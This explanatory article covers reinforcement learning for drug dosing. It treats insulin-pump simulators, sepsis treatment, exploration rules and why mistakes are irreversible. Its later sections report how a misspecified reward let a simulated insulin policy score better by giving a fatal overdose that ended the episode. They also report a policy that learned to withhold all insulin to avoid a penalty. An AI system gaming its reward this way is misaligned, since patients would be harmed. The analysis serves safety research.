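# Exploration and Unsafe Doses in Healthcare Reinforcement Learning

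## How reinforcement learning is applied to drug dosing

In reinforcement learning, software learns which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. In medicine, the actions are often drug doses. Researchers have tried the method on insulin for diabetes, fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, anaesthesia, and cancer treatment. It suits dosing because each dose changes the patient's condition, and therefore the right next dose, while the outcome that matters may come hours or years later. Very little of this work has reached ordinary care. In a survey of the field, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) found many treatment rules derived from past records but few tests of whether those rules help patients.

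Reinforcement learning can harm patients in two ways. During training, the software has to try doses to learn their effects, and some of them may be dangerous. After training, the resulting dosing rule may recommend a harmful or fatal dose because the reward formula or the data made that dose look best. A hospital that never lets software experiment on patients avoids harm during training, but it can still end up with a rule that overdoses people.

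### An insulin pump as a decision problem

People with type 1 diabetes cannot make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and must take it for life. An "artificial pancreas" combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a program that sets the dose. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020), Fox, Lee and colleagues trained such a program on simulated patients. The sensor gives a reading every five minutes, so the program makes 288 decisions a day.

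The state, s, is the information the program uses to choose a dose. Fox and colleagues used the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses, 48 of each. The action, a, is the next dose, which can be zero or any positive amount. The transition is the step from one state to the next, s′. It depends on chance as well as the dose, because their program has no information about upcoming meals. After each step, the reward function gives a score, r = R(s, a). For a pump, the score is typically a penalty that grows as glucose leaves the healthy range. The policy, π, maps each state to a dose, a = π(s). An episode is one run of treatment from start to finish, and it ends early if the patient dies.

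The readings show only part of the patient's condition. The simulator that Fox and colleagues used tracks 13 quantities inside the body, but the program receives only a noisy sensor reading and its own past doses. Two patients can have the same reading but need very different doses because one has an empty stomach and the other has just eaten a plate of pasta.

Training tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over time with later rewards counted less:

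G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight of later rewards shrinks. Fox and colleagues used 0.99. With five-minute steps, a penalty one hour away (12 steps) counts at 89% of its full size, a penalty four hours away at 62%, and a penalty a day away at about 5.5%. A γ of 0.9 would cut the weight of a penalty four hours away to 0.6%, which would make it a poor choice for a drug whose worst effects arrive hours after the dose.

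### Value estimates and how training corrects them

The value estimate, Q(s, a), is the learner's prediction of the return if the pump gives dose a in state s and then carries on under the policy. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, makes this prediction manageable by splitting the return into the next reward and everything after it. For the best possible policy it reads:

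Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over the states that might come next, and the maximum is over the doses a′ available five minutes later.

Q-learning, one of the oldest reinforcement learning algorithms, turns the equation into a procedure. After each step, it moves the old estimate part of the way towards what the step suggests:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

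The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the old estimate toward a new target. In an invented example, a patient's glucose is 180 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre), somewhat high after a meal, and the pump gives 2 units of insulin. The current estimate for that choice is −50. Over the next five minutes the reward is −3, and the best estimate in the new state is −40. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is therefore −3 + 0.99 × (−40) = −42.6, which is 7.4 higher than the old estimate. If α = 0.1, the estimate rises by 0.74, to −49.26.

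The estimated value of the 2-unit dose has now risen slightly, although the insulin has hardly begun to work. If the dose causes dangerously low glucose three hours later, the penalty will come 36 steps after the dose, and this simplest form of Q-learning carries it back only one step per update. The estimate for a harmful dose can therefore stay high for a long stretch of training before it reflects the harm.

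Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the procedure reaches the right values if it stores them in a table and tries every action repeatedly in every state. This requirement is reasonable in a game, but an insulin pump would have to repeatedly give the largest dose on its list to people whose glucose is already low. Practical systems explore far less and therefore lose this guarantee.

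Fox and colleagues encountered a version of the problem even in simulation. They first tried a form of Q-learning that replaces the table with a neural network but still needs a fixed list of doses. They could not find a list that covered a day's needs and left room to experiment, because large doses at the wrong moment are dangerous, so they switched to an algorithm that chooses doses from a continuous range.

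### What insulin does, and when

Insulin lowers blood glucose by making tissues such as muscle and fat take up more of it and by making the liver release less. Both effects lag behind the dose. A pump puts insulin under the skin, from where it has to seep into the blood, and the tissues then respond gradually. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, write the tissue response as

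dX/dt = −p · X(t) + p · [I(t) − I_b]

where X is insulin's action on the tissues, I its concentration in the blood, I_b the patient's usual baseline concentration and p a rate that differs between patients. The action keeps moving towards the level that the blood concentration calls for, without ever jumping there. If p were 0.02 per minute, a sudden lasting rise in blood insulin would take about 35 minutes to reach half its effect, on top of the delay under the skin. The action fades just as slowly. The sensor adds a lag of its own, since it measures glucose in the fluid between cells and this trails the glucose in the blood.

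A program that responds only to the latest glucose reading will tend to give too much insulin. If glucose is high, it gives a dose, and if glucose is just as high five minutes later, it gives another. It can do this a dozen times in an hour. By the time the early doses take effect, the later ones are already under the skin and cannot be removed. The pump can only stop delivering insulin. Reenberg notes in a thesis on artificial pancreases that current systems deliver only insulin and cannot raise glucose.

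The margin for error in insulin dosing is small. By a rule of thumb that Dalla Man and colleagues built into their simulator, each unit of insulin lowers glucose, in mg/dL, by 1,700 divided by the patient's total daily units. For an adult on 47 units a day, that is about 36 mg/dL, so 2 units too many take a reading of 140 down to 68, just below the 70 mg/dL threshold for hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood glucose). *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes virtual adults whose daily insulin ranges from about 21 to 98 units. By the same rule, 2 extra units would lower glucose by about 35 mg/dL in the least sensitive of them and about 160 mg/dL in the most sensitive.

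Severe hypoglycaemia deprives the brain of fuel. Schmidt (2018), in a review in the *Danish Medical Journal*, lists seizures, coma and, in the worst case, death as consequences. A large insulin overdose can cause these within hours. The body can't be relied on to correct low glucose by itself. Its response to glucagon, the hormone that makes the liver release glucose, weakens the longer a person has had diabetes, and insulin's effect on glucose grows stronger as glucose falls into the low range.

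Too little insulin usually causes harm slowly, as years of high glucose damage large and small blood vessels. But diabetic ketoacidosis can begin within hours when a pump stops delivering insulin, because pump users have no reserve of long-acting insulin. Without enough insulin, the body burns fat instead of glucose and releases acids called ketones, which can build up to a lethal level. A policy that prevents all low glucose by withholding insulin is therefore also unsafe.

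### Fluids and vasopressors in sepsis

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Blood vessels widen and leak, blood pressure drops, and the organs receive too little blood. Doctors give fluid through a vein to refill the circulation, but excess fluid leaks into the lungs and other tissues and can make breathing harder. If fluid does not restore the pressure, they add a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Too low a dose leaves the organs short of blood, while too high a dose strains the heart and can cut off blood flow to the fingers, toes or gut.

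Treating sepsis is quite a different decision problem from controlling the pump. The action is a pair of doses, and the state is an incomplete set of vital signs and laboratory results. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reports that most recent studies of this type divide the record into equal blocks, typically of four hours. Four-hour blocks allow six decisions a day, compared with the pump's 288. The main outcome, survival, is observed only once, at the end. Sepsis data are also confounded in a way that simulated pump data are not, because the sickest patients get the most aggressive treatment, often for reasons missing from the record. A strong dose and a bad outcome can therefore occur together without one causing the other.

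### Patients, simulators and records

In online learning, a policy learns from the results of its own actions, so using it on real patients means experimenting with their treatment. This can be acceptable for low-stakes actions, and Zhao notes that health apps can randomise their messages in a way that would be unethical for a high-risk therapy. For powerful drugs, researchers mostly use other methods.

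One alternative is to learn online from a simulator. De Carlo, Tosca and Magni (2025), in *Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies by Integrating Reinforcement Learning and PK-PD Models*, applied Q-learning to a mathematical model of how the drug givinostat changes blood-cell counts in polycythaemia vera, a disease in which the body makes too many blood cells. Fox and colleagues simulated more than 2.1 million hours, or about 240 years, of glucose control. Their learned policies cut the total time in hypoglycaemia from 4,610 days under a baseline controller to 6 days. The simulation exposed no real patients to hypoglycaemia, but it also doesn't establish that real patients would do as well.

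The other alternative is offline learning, which Zhao describes as the usual approach in healthcare. The software learns from a fixed set of past treatment records and tries nothing new, so training puts no patient at risk. But the software also cannot check what happens when its policy departs from what the doctors did. Separate methods have been developed to address this problem.

Some studies combine these sources. *GUIDE* (2026), a project on advice for people with type 1 diabetes, fitted a simulator to patients' own data and tested its policies there. Frost and colleagues instead generated artificial records from a diabetes simulator, trained policies on them offline, and then ran the finished policies in the same simulator to measure their performance. Researchers can't do that last step with hospital records alone.

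### The UVA/Padova diabetes simulator

Most of the insulin experiments use the same simulator, developed at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova. Its equations describe how glucose enters the blood from the gut and liver, how it leaves through the brain, kidneys and other tissues, and how insulin travels from the skin to the blood. The simulator also imitates the errors of commercial sensors and the stepwise delivery of commercial pumps. Each virtual patient is one set of values for the equations' parameters, and the full version has 300 virtual patients, split evenly between adults, adolescents and children. *Diabetes Technology*, a review of the field, reports that simulating a day takes under two seconds. At that speed, the 2.1 million hours simulated by Fox and colleagues would take about two days.

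In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal tests of insulin-dosing algorithms. That April it allowed a clinical trial to proceed based only on simulated safety results. Kovatchev and colleagues, who built the simulator, cautioned that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in the body, and that simulation comes before clinical trials but does not replace them.

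Reinforcement learning researchers mostly use an open copy by Xie (2018), *A Type-1 Diabetes simulator implemented in Python for Reinforcement Learning purpose*. It has 30 virtual patients, ten from each age group, and its description restricts it to research. Papers often call it FDA-approved, but the agency's decision concerned the original simulator. More importantly, Xie copied the 2008 version, which lacks features that later versions added.

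The most serious gap is in how the simulator handles low glucose. *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* reports that later trials of automated insulin delivery found hypoglycaemia far more often in real patients than in the 2008 virtual ones. The 2008 equations had no glucagon response and did not increase insulin's effect as glucose fell. The 2013 version added both, and its predicted rate of lows agreed well with 96 after-meal glucose records from 24 patients. An experiment on the open copy is thus more likely to undercount lows than to overcount them, and undercounting makes a policy that doses aggressively look safer than it is.

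Another weakness is that the 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator are valid for only a single meal, according to Dalla Man and colleagues. Users can simulate several meals in a row, but the results "would not be realistic" because the patient's parameters never change. The same meal gives the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. In *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*, Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018) extended the valid range to one day by adding insulin sensitivity that varies through the day and the rise in glucose that many patients have around dawn. Fox and colleagues used the 2008 equations to evaluate their policies over thousands of days.

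The virtual children call for particular caution because the developers of the 2008 version had reliable parameter data only for adults without diabetes. They adjusted the averages to represent adults with type 1 diabetes, then adjusted them again, with higher insulin sensitivity, to represent children. As *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* points out, the simulator also leaves out exercise, which is a common cause of low blood sugar. Newer simulators fill some of these gaps. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the same family of equations to type 2 diabetes and to virtual patients who do not always follow advice.

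## Why exploration is safe in games and dangerous with patients

A program that learns from its own actions has to explore, which means sometimes trying an action to learn its effect even though another currently looks better. Without exploration, it can get stuck on an inferior action. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of three options that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. If a program that doesn't explore tries the 70% option first and succeeds twice, it keeps choosing that option because its estimate for the untested ones is still 50%. A dosing program could settle on a mediocre dose in the same way. The standard remedies all make the program give some doses that look worse or that it has little data on.

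### How programs choose what to try

The most common exploration rules are still simple, according to *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020). Under the simplest, ε-greedy, the program takes the action with the highest value estimate with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise it picks from all |A| actions with equal probability, so each action other than the highest-valued one is chosen with probability ε/|A| (*A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

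Suppose a program controlling a pump chooses a dose at random 1% of the time (ε = 0.01), and one in ten of the available doses would be dangerous in the patient's present condition. With 288 decisions a day, the program makes an average of 2.88 random choices a day, of which 0.288 are dangerous, or about one every 3.5 days. The chance of a week without a dangerous random dose is about 13%. Lowering ε to 0.001 reduces the rate to about one every 35 days, but the program then needs ten times as long to try each dose the same number of times, so it gives just as many dangerous doses in the process.

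The one-in-ten figure is an assumption, but a plausible one. In *Bootstrapping Personalized Insulin Therapy via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Basu, Kondrup and colleagues (2026) gave their program 11 possible doses, from 0 to 2.5 units for an adult, and kept them small because high doses could be fatal. By the simulator's rule of thumb, 2.5 units would still take an adult on 47 units a day from 140 mg/dL down to about 50. That dose alone is one eleventh of the options, which is close to one in ten.

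A constant ε also means that the random choices never stop, even for doses that have already proved harmful. In *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) proposed shrinking ε as the number of decisions n grows, using the formula ε = cK/(d²n), capped at 1. K is the number of actions, d is at most the gap in average reward between the best action and the runner-up, and c is a constant of about 5 or more. For a pump, this makes the beginning worse. With 11 possible doses and a gap of 0.1 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, the program would choose its first 5,500 doses entirely at random, which takes 19 days.

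When doses lie on a continuous scale, the program can instead add random noise to the dose it would otherwise give. Most trials stay close to the current best dose. But an insulin dose can't go below zero, so the noise can raise the average dose. Suppose the policy's dose is 0.1 units every five minutes and the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 units. The noise can subtract at most 0.1 units but can add a unit or more. The average dose rises to about 0.25 units, and the daily total goes from 29 units to 73. A standard deviation of 0.05 units barely changes the average, but then the program learns almost nothing about doses above 0.2 units.

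*Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes adding an entropy bonus to the objective that training maximises, so that the policy keeps taking varied actions. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. It is zero if the policy always gives the same dose and highest if every dose is equally likely. For a single decision, the best policy under such a bonus picks each dose with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the dose's estimated value and τ sets the size of the bonus. If two doses have estimated values of 0.8 and 0.1, the program gives the worse one about eight times a day at τ = 0.2 and about once every four days at τ = 0.1. A low estimate therefore protects the patient by making a harmful dose rarer, but only once the estimate reflects the delayed harm.

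Upper confidence bounds use no randomness at all. The program gives whichever dose has the highest score on

mean + √(2 ln t / N)

where the mean is the dose's average reward so far, between 0 and 1, N is the number of times the program has given that dose, and t is the number of doses it has given in total. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. Take a usual dose with a mean of 0.8 after 1,000 trials and an extreme dose with a mean of 0.1 after a single trial. The usual dose scores 0.8 + 0.12 = 0.92. The extreme one scores 0.1 + 3.7 = 3.8, so the program gives it again. If its average stays at 0.1, the program gives it 20 more times in a row before the bonus has shrunk enough. On a pump that would be 100 minutes of extreme doses.

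Auer and colleagues proved that this rule keeps regret low, where regret is the reward lost by not always taking the best action. They showed that, on average, it tries an inferior action at most about 8 ln n / Δ² times in n decisions, where Δ is the gap in average reward between that action and the best one. For the extreme dose, with a gap of 0.7, the limit after a year of pump decisions is just over 190 trials. A better rule could need fewer, but Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that any rule with low regret on every problem must keep trying inferior actions, and that the number of trials grows with ln n. If each reward is either a success or a failure, their formula gives roughly ten extreme doses in the year.

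Thompson sampling was proposed in 1933 for clinical trials. The program keeps a probability distribution over how good each dose might be, draws one value from each distribution, and gives the dose with the highest draw. Russo and colleagues give an example with two well-tested options, which succeed about 60% and 40% of the time, and a barely tested one with an expected success rate of 40%. The program picks the 60% option 82% of the time, the barely tested one 18% of the time, and the well-tested 40% option almost never. This wastes far fewer trials than ε-greedy, which would explore the other two options equally often. But if the barely tested option were an insulin dose whose harm takes three hours to appear, the program would give it six or seven times before the first bad result appeared.

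*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes undirected exploration, which picks actions at random, from directed exploration, which seeks out rare or informative actions. Directed exploration wastes fewer trials. But some drug doses are rare because doctors know they are dangerous, so an algorithm that seeks out rare doses will select them.

### Restarting after a mistake

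In a game, none of this does much damage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) points out that the worst result in an Atari game is a lower score or a damaged character. When the game ends, the program starts another one and keeps everything it has learned. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), on reinforcement learning in games, attributes the breakthroughs in Go to well-judged exploration. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani et al., 2021) credits much of reinforcement learning's success to settings like these, where exploration is fast and unconstrained.

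Exploration is as safe with a simulated patient as it is in a game. Fox and colleagues used 16.5 years of data per simulated patient. At one dangerous dose every 3.5 days, a real patient would receive more than 1,700 dangerous doses in that time. If each dose had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being fatal, the patient would have an 82% chance of dying before training finished.

### Learning guarantees and the absorbing state

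Most of the mathematical guarantees for exploration assume that the learner can recover from any mistake. Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, make the assumption visible. They proved that the regret of their algorithm after T steps grows no faster than about

D · S · √(A · T)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and D the diameter. The diameter is the average number of steps it takes to get from one state to another by the fastest policy, for the pair of states where this takes longest. It enters the formula because a bad action may put the learner in a bad region, and getting out again costs up to D steps of lost reward. If a low takes two hours to correct, D is at least 24 steps on a pump.

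Death is an absorbing state, meaning no action leads out of it. The time from death to any other state is infinite, so D is infinite too. The formula then puts no limit on the loss, and the algorithm runs as before but without a guarantee.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) calls the missing property ergodicity, which it informally defines as meaning that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Moldovan and Abbeel complain that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technicality, though it rarely holds in practice because most physical systems would break before the learner had explored much. They propose measuring a policy's safety by the probability that the system could still return to its starting state if someone stopped the experiment at an arbitrary moment. For an insulin pump, this would be the probability of returning the patient's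 glucose to normal.

A list of safe actions is not enough to make a policy safe, because a safe policy and an unsafe one can use the same action. For example, two units from an insulin pump may be harmless if a pause follows, but they are harmful if the pump delivers them every five minutes.

Researchers have several ways to restore the guarantees. One is to reset the system at the end of each episode. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018) note in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* that standard test problems such as Atari games have this reset built in. Another is to change the definition of success. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes theories that compare the program only with the best policy starting from the state the program has reached. By this standard,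 a program that has killed its patient performs perfectly from then on, because every dose is equally useless after death.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a theorem about agents that are certain to become optimal, in the forgiving sense, in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. Unless some course of action brings near-perfect rewards forever, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently out of the agent's reach. The paper's example is the agent's own destruction, but the theorem also covers a patient's death. It also applies to a version of Thompson sampling. A real dosing program runs for a limited time and can rule out most conceivable environments in advance, so the theorem doesn't predict what an insulin pump will do.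 But it does show that a better exploration rule can't solve the problem without extra knowledge or help.

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the danger of exploration with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand, so no learner can do better than guess. Doing better requires adding something to the problem, and the two obvious additions both suit insulin dosing poorly.

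One candidate is a safe default. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) let the program abstain whenever a situation looks too unfamiliar. They removed the usual lower limit on rewards, so one action can be arbitrarily bad, and proved that a single incautious first trial can then make expected regret infinite. Their cautious algorithm avoids this, but it relies on abstaining always being safe. For an insulin pump, abstaining would mean giving no insulin, which is safe for a while and then leads to ketoacidosis.

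The other candidate is a human adviser. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that in general a program must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If the adviser's decisions follow a pattern simple enough to learn, the program can ask less and less often. Until the program has learned enough of that pattern, a doctor might face up to 288 questions a day from each pump.

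### The origin of "safe exploration"

Engineers used the phrase "safe exploration" before AI safety researchers adopted it. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) wanted to train controllers for industrial plants without wrecking the plants. They called a transition fatal if its reward fell below a damage threshold, and a state supercritical if no policy starting there could guarantee avoiding a fatal transition. They also stated that random choice and ε-greedy are not safe.

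The test case was a simplified gas turbine in which more fuel gives more power but also feeds a damaging vibration. In many of its states, the reward is still high but damage can no longer be avoided. With fuel at 0.9 and vibration at 2, for example, the reward is high, at about 3.1. Even if the controller cuts fuel at every step from then on, the reward falls below the damage threshold of −1 on the fourth step. A patient with a normal glucose reading but an hour's worth of excess insulin under the skin is in much the same position, unless someone gives them sugar.

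Amodei and colleagues brought the term "safe exploration" to a wider audience in 2016, listing it among five practical problems in AI safety and calling it arguably the most studied of them. They warned that exploration that follows a consistent plan could do more harm than random actions, because a bad plan carried out steadily goes further wrong. They also argued that a little prior knowledge often shows which experiment is safer. For example, buying a book about tigers is a safer way to learn about them than buying a tiger. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later defined safe exploration as minimising the harm from an algorithm's learning process. It examined crashes of self-driving vehicles and placed much of the blame on the people and companies responsible for safety measures, not only on the algorithm.

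### The argument against exploring on patients

The case against letting a program explore on patients has four premises:

1. A program can learn what a dose does to a patient only by giving it.
2. Some of the effects are irreversible.
3. Nobody can reset a patient and try again.
4. The patient who bears the risk may not be the one who benefits.

If all four hold, exploration will sometimes do permanent harm to a person who gains nothing from it.

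The premise about learning is the weakest. By the simulator's rule of thumb, giving an adult on 47 units of insulin a day 20 units at once would lower their glucose by more than 700 mg/dL, several times the amount in their blood, so nobody needs to test that dose to know it is dangerous. A program also doesn't have to repeat a failed treatment just to measure the failure more exactly, as *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021) explains with the example of a doctor who learns on the job.

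Researchers use simulators and existing records in place of many other trials on patients. Harry Emerson of the University of Bristol told The Engineer that trial and error "could expose a real-world patient to unsafe insulin doses", and Emerson's team had its program learn from existing glucose data instead. Basu and colleagues trained a model of glucose on virtual patients and let their program explore inside the model. The model predicted the right glucose range 91% of the time in records from real people with diabetes. But real people seldom take extreme doses, so this accuracy is weak evidence that the model can predict the effects of an overdose.

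Some learning still has to happen on the individual. For a new patient, Basu and colleagues use the model of an earlier patient who responds to insulin in a similar way. To find out who was similar, they gave each virtual patient the smallest dose on the list and watched their glucose, which is also exploration, though very mild.

Whether harm can be reversed depends on the situation as much as on the dose. A person who notices low blood glucose can raise it by eating or drinking something sugary, which the pump alone can't do, but only if they are awake, recognise the symptoms and can swallow. The same 2 extra units of insulin might be a nuisance at lunch and a serious danger to someone asleep alone. In sepsis, a doctor can turn a vasopressor down, but this does not revive tissue that has already died from lack of blood.

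A game can be restarted after any mistake, but an error that kills a patient or injures the brain cannot be undone. Resetting is more plausible for mild errors in diabetes care, whose effects pass within hours. Glucose often returns to a similar level each morning, so a patient with diabetes does offer something like repeated episodes.

A person with diabetes may wear the same insulin pump for years and benefit from what it learned in the first month. But a patient with sepsis is usually in intensive care only briefly, so almost everything a program learns from that patient helps someone else. Formal dose-finding trials use consent and outside review to manage this conflict between the interests of current and future patients.

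Doctors routinely adjust doses by trial. When someone starts insulin, the doctor typically begins with a low dose and raises it in small steps, checking the readings in between. If all exploration were unacceptable, this practice would be too. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice learning to fly a model helicopter, who lifts it just off the ground and sets it down again, keeping it low enough to land safely if switched off. Both the doctor and the novice make small changes, wait to see the effects, and stay where they can still recover from a mistake.

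Exploration is therefore unsafe for patients if it ignores how bad an outcome could be and whether the patient could recover. Choosing randomly across a pump's whole range is unsafe however small ε is. So is giving an extreme dose a bonus because it is untried, or using noise or entropy bonuses large enough to reach dangerous doses. Thompson sampling is also unsafe if the program starts out treating an extreme dose as at least as promising as a normal one, although a starting distribution based on physiology would make it pick extreme doses very rarely.

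A program can still explore safely by making small changes to a dose already known to be safe, provided that it waits for the full effect before the next trial and someone can treat low blood sugar. Insulin takes hours to have its full effect, so the program could run only a handful of trials a day instead of 288. It would also need to know in advance how small the changes must be for each patient, since sensitivity to insulin varies so much.

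## How a fatal insulin dose can maximise the reward

A policy can be dangerous even if its training harmed nobody, because a fatal dose may score better than poor treatment. Fox and colleagues recognised this flaw in their design while training an insulin program on virtual patients. Their reward function applied a penalty at every step until the episode ended, which happened early if glucose became extremely low or high. A program that controlled glucose badly could therefore raise its score by giving a large overdose.

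### The glucose risk score

The penalty was the Magni risk function, a score from a 2007 paper on insulin control that turns a glucose reading into a single number. For a glucose level b in mg/dL it is

risk(b) = 10 · (3.5506 · ((ln b)^0.8353 − 3.7932))²

where ln is the natural logarithm. The reward at each step is −risk(b). The risk is zero at about 139 mg/dL and rises on both sides, but it rises much faster towards low glucose. It reaches 25 at 70 mg/dL, which is 69 below the ideal, and also at 280, which is 141 above it. At 50 mg/dL it is 56, and at 10 it is 402. As a judgement of single readings this is sensible, since lows are the more urgent danger.

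The formula is misprinted in Fox and colleagues' paper, with the inner bracket in the wrong place and a multiplier of 3.35506. As printed, it gives a risk of 553 at 70 mg/dL and 1,087 at 280 mg/dL, although the paper gives 25 for both. Its lowest risk is at about 3 mg/dL, so it would directly reward a program for killing the patient. The version above gives 25 at both levels and appears in the code for a later study, *Offline RL for Safer Glucose Control*. Another insulin study, *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*, corrects the bracket but keeps the misprinted paper's multiplier, which gives about 22.

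The error almost certainly did not affect the experiments. Fox and colleagues report median risks of about 4 to 9. Under the printed formula, even a patient with perfectly normal glucose would score in the hundreds.

### Why an early death can score well

Fox and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so the same loss at every step adds up to 100 times that loss over an endless run. If glucose stays at 250 mg/dL, the risk is 17.6 per step and the return is about −1,760. If it stays at 180, the upper end of the usual target range, the risk is 3.5 and the return is about −350.

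Now suppose that an overdose takes a patient from 250 to 10 mg/dL in one hour, with glucose falling by 20 at each five-minute step. The penalty is 13 points at the first new reading, 230. It drops almost to zero as glucose passes through the healthy range, then climbs to 129 at 30 mg/dL and 402 at 10. After discounting, the total reward is about −600, and more than half of that comes from the last step. The episode then ends, so there are no further penalties.

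By this score, killing the patient within an hour is about three times better than leaving their blood glucose at 250 mg/dL, but worse than keeping it at 180 mg/dL. Killing the patient and keeping them alive score the same when their glucose would otherwise stay near 195 mg/dL.

The assumed fall in glucose is fast for insulin that has to be absorbed from under the skin. If the same fall took two hours, the return would be about −860 and the break-even point would move to about 209 mg/dL, so a fatal dose would still earn a higher return than a constant glucose of 250 mg/dL.

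The flaw affects learning through the Bellman equation. When an episode ends, there is no next state, so the program sets the future value to zero. Every reward here is zero or negative, so zero is also the highest value any state can have, and death gets the same value as perfect glucose forever.

Good control scores better than death, so Fox and colleagues go too far when they write that ending the episode as quickly as possible maximises the total reward. But a program at the start of training has not yet learned good control, so its value estimates reflect the poor results it currently gets. Even the finished policies were not far from the break-even point. Their median risk was 6.5 per step, which would give a total reward of −650 over an endless run. A conventional controller in the same experiment had a median risk of 8.86, which would give −886.

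A lower discount factor would weaken the incentive. At 0.9, the one-hour death scores about −237 and a constant 250 mg/dL scores −176, so death no longer gives the higher reward. But the program would then also ignore most of an overdose's delayed harm. A higher discount factor gives future penalties more weight, so avoiding them through an early death increases the total reward more.

### Two ways to repair the reward

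Fox and colleagues' main repair was a termination penalty of −100,000, which applied when glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000 mg/dL. When they adapted a trained policy to a new patient, they replaced the penalty with a bonus of 100 at every step. The table applies both repairs to the worked example.

| What happens to the patient | Original reward | With a −100,000 termination penalty | With +100 at every step |
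|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose stays at 180 mg/dL | −350 | −350 | +9,650 |
| Glucose stays at 250 mg/dL | −1,760 | −1,760 | +8,240 |
| Glucose falls from 250 to 10 in an hour and the episode ends | −600 | −90,100 | +540 |

After discounting, the termination penalty is a little less than 100,000 because it arrives on the twelfth step. It is still far larger than any total penalty the patient could accumulate while alive. The worst glucose level that does not end the episode is 10 mg/dL, and staying there forever would give a total discounted penalty of about 40,200.

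Adding a constant to every reward would not change which policy scores best if all episodes had the same length. It works here because the patient's death ends the episode, and no more reward is added after that. An episode that never ends gains 10,000 points from the constant, while one that ends in death after twelve steps gains only about 1,140.

Even with a shift of 100, the reward is negative when glucose is below about 36 or above about 573 mg/dL, because the risk there is above 100. Each further step at those levels still lowers the score. Fox and colleagues judged the penalty's extra protection unnecessary for this stage because their starting policies were already stable. They also found that removing the penalty made returns more consistent during training.

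The penalty had a harmful side effect in one virtual adolescent, whose glucose stayed below 1,000 mg/dL for the full ten days without any insulin. A policy that gave none therefore never incurred the penalty. Programs trained from scratch on this patient reliably learned to give no insulin, which would cause ketoacidosis in a real person, and stopped exploring. The patient's glucose was too high 97% of the time, compared with 39.2% under a policy first trained on another patient.

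The program stopped treating the patient because treatment could lower its expected score. Even a constant blood glucose of 600 mg/dL scores only about −10,600 over an endless run. If trying to improve on that carries more than a 12% chance of a fatal fall in glucose within the hour, doing nothing has the higher expected score. A program still choosing doses almost at random could easily exceed that risk. A penalty large enough to rule out killing the patient can therefore also discourage treatment.

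### Results in simulated patients

Fox and colleagues counted a ten-day test run as a catastrophic failure if glucose fell below 5 mg/dL at any point. In six virtual patients, some chosen because their glucose was hard to control, the termination penalty cut the failure rate from 4.2% to 0.2%.

This is good evidence that the penalty makes training safer, but weaker evidence that the failing policies had learned to cause an early death, because unstable training can also produce overdoses by accident. The 4.2% may understate the problem. Fox and colleagues normally discarded obviously unsafe versions of a policy before testing, which would have excluded many policies that killed reliably.

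That discarding step mattered a great deal. Training saved a new version of the policy after every 20 simulated days, and performance varied sharply from one version to the next. Across all 30 patients, the choice of version changed the failure rate as follows:

- When Fox and colleagues tested the last version, 44.56% of runs failed.
- When they chose the version with the lowest average risk in a ten-day trial run, 19.39% failed.
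- When they first rejected every version that let glucose drop below 30 mg/dL in the trial run, and then chose by lowest risk, 0.07% failed.

These policies had all trained with the termination penalty, which corrected the ranking of death and survival but did not make the average score a safe way to choose a policy. A policy can have a low average risk over ten days and still make a rare, fatal mistake. The 30 mg/dL rule worked because it used the worst reading instead of the average.

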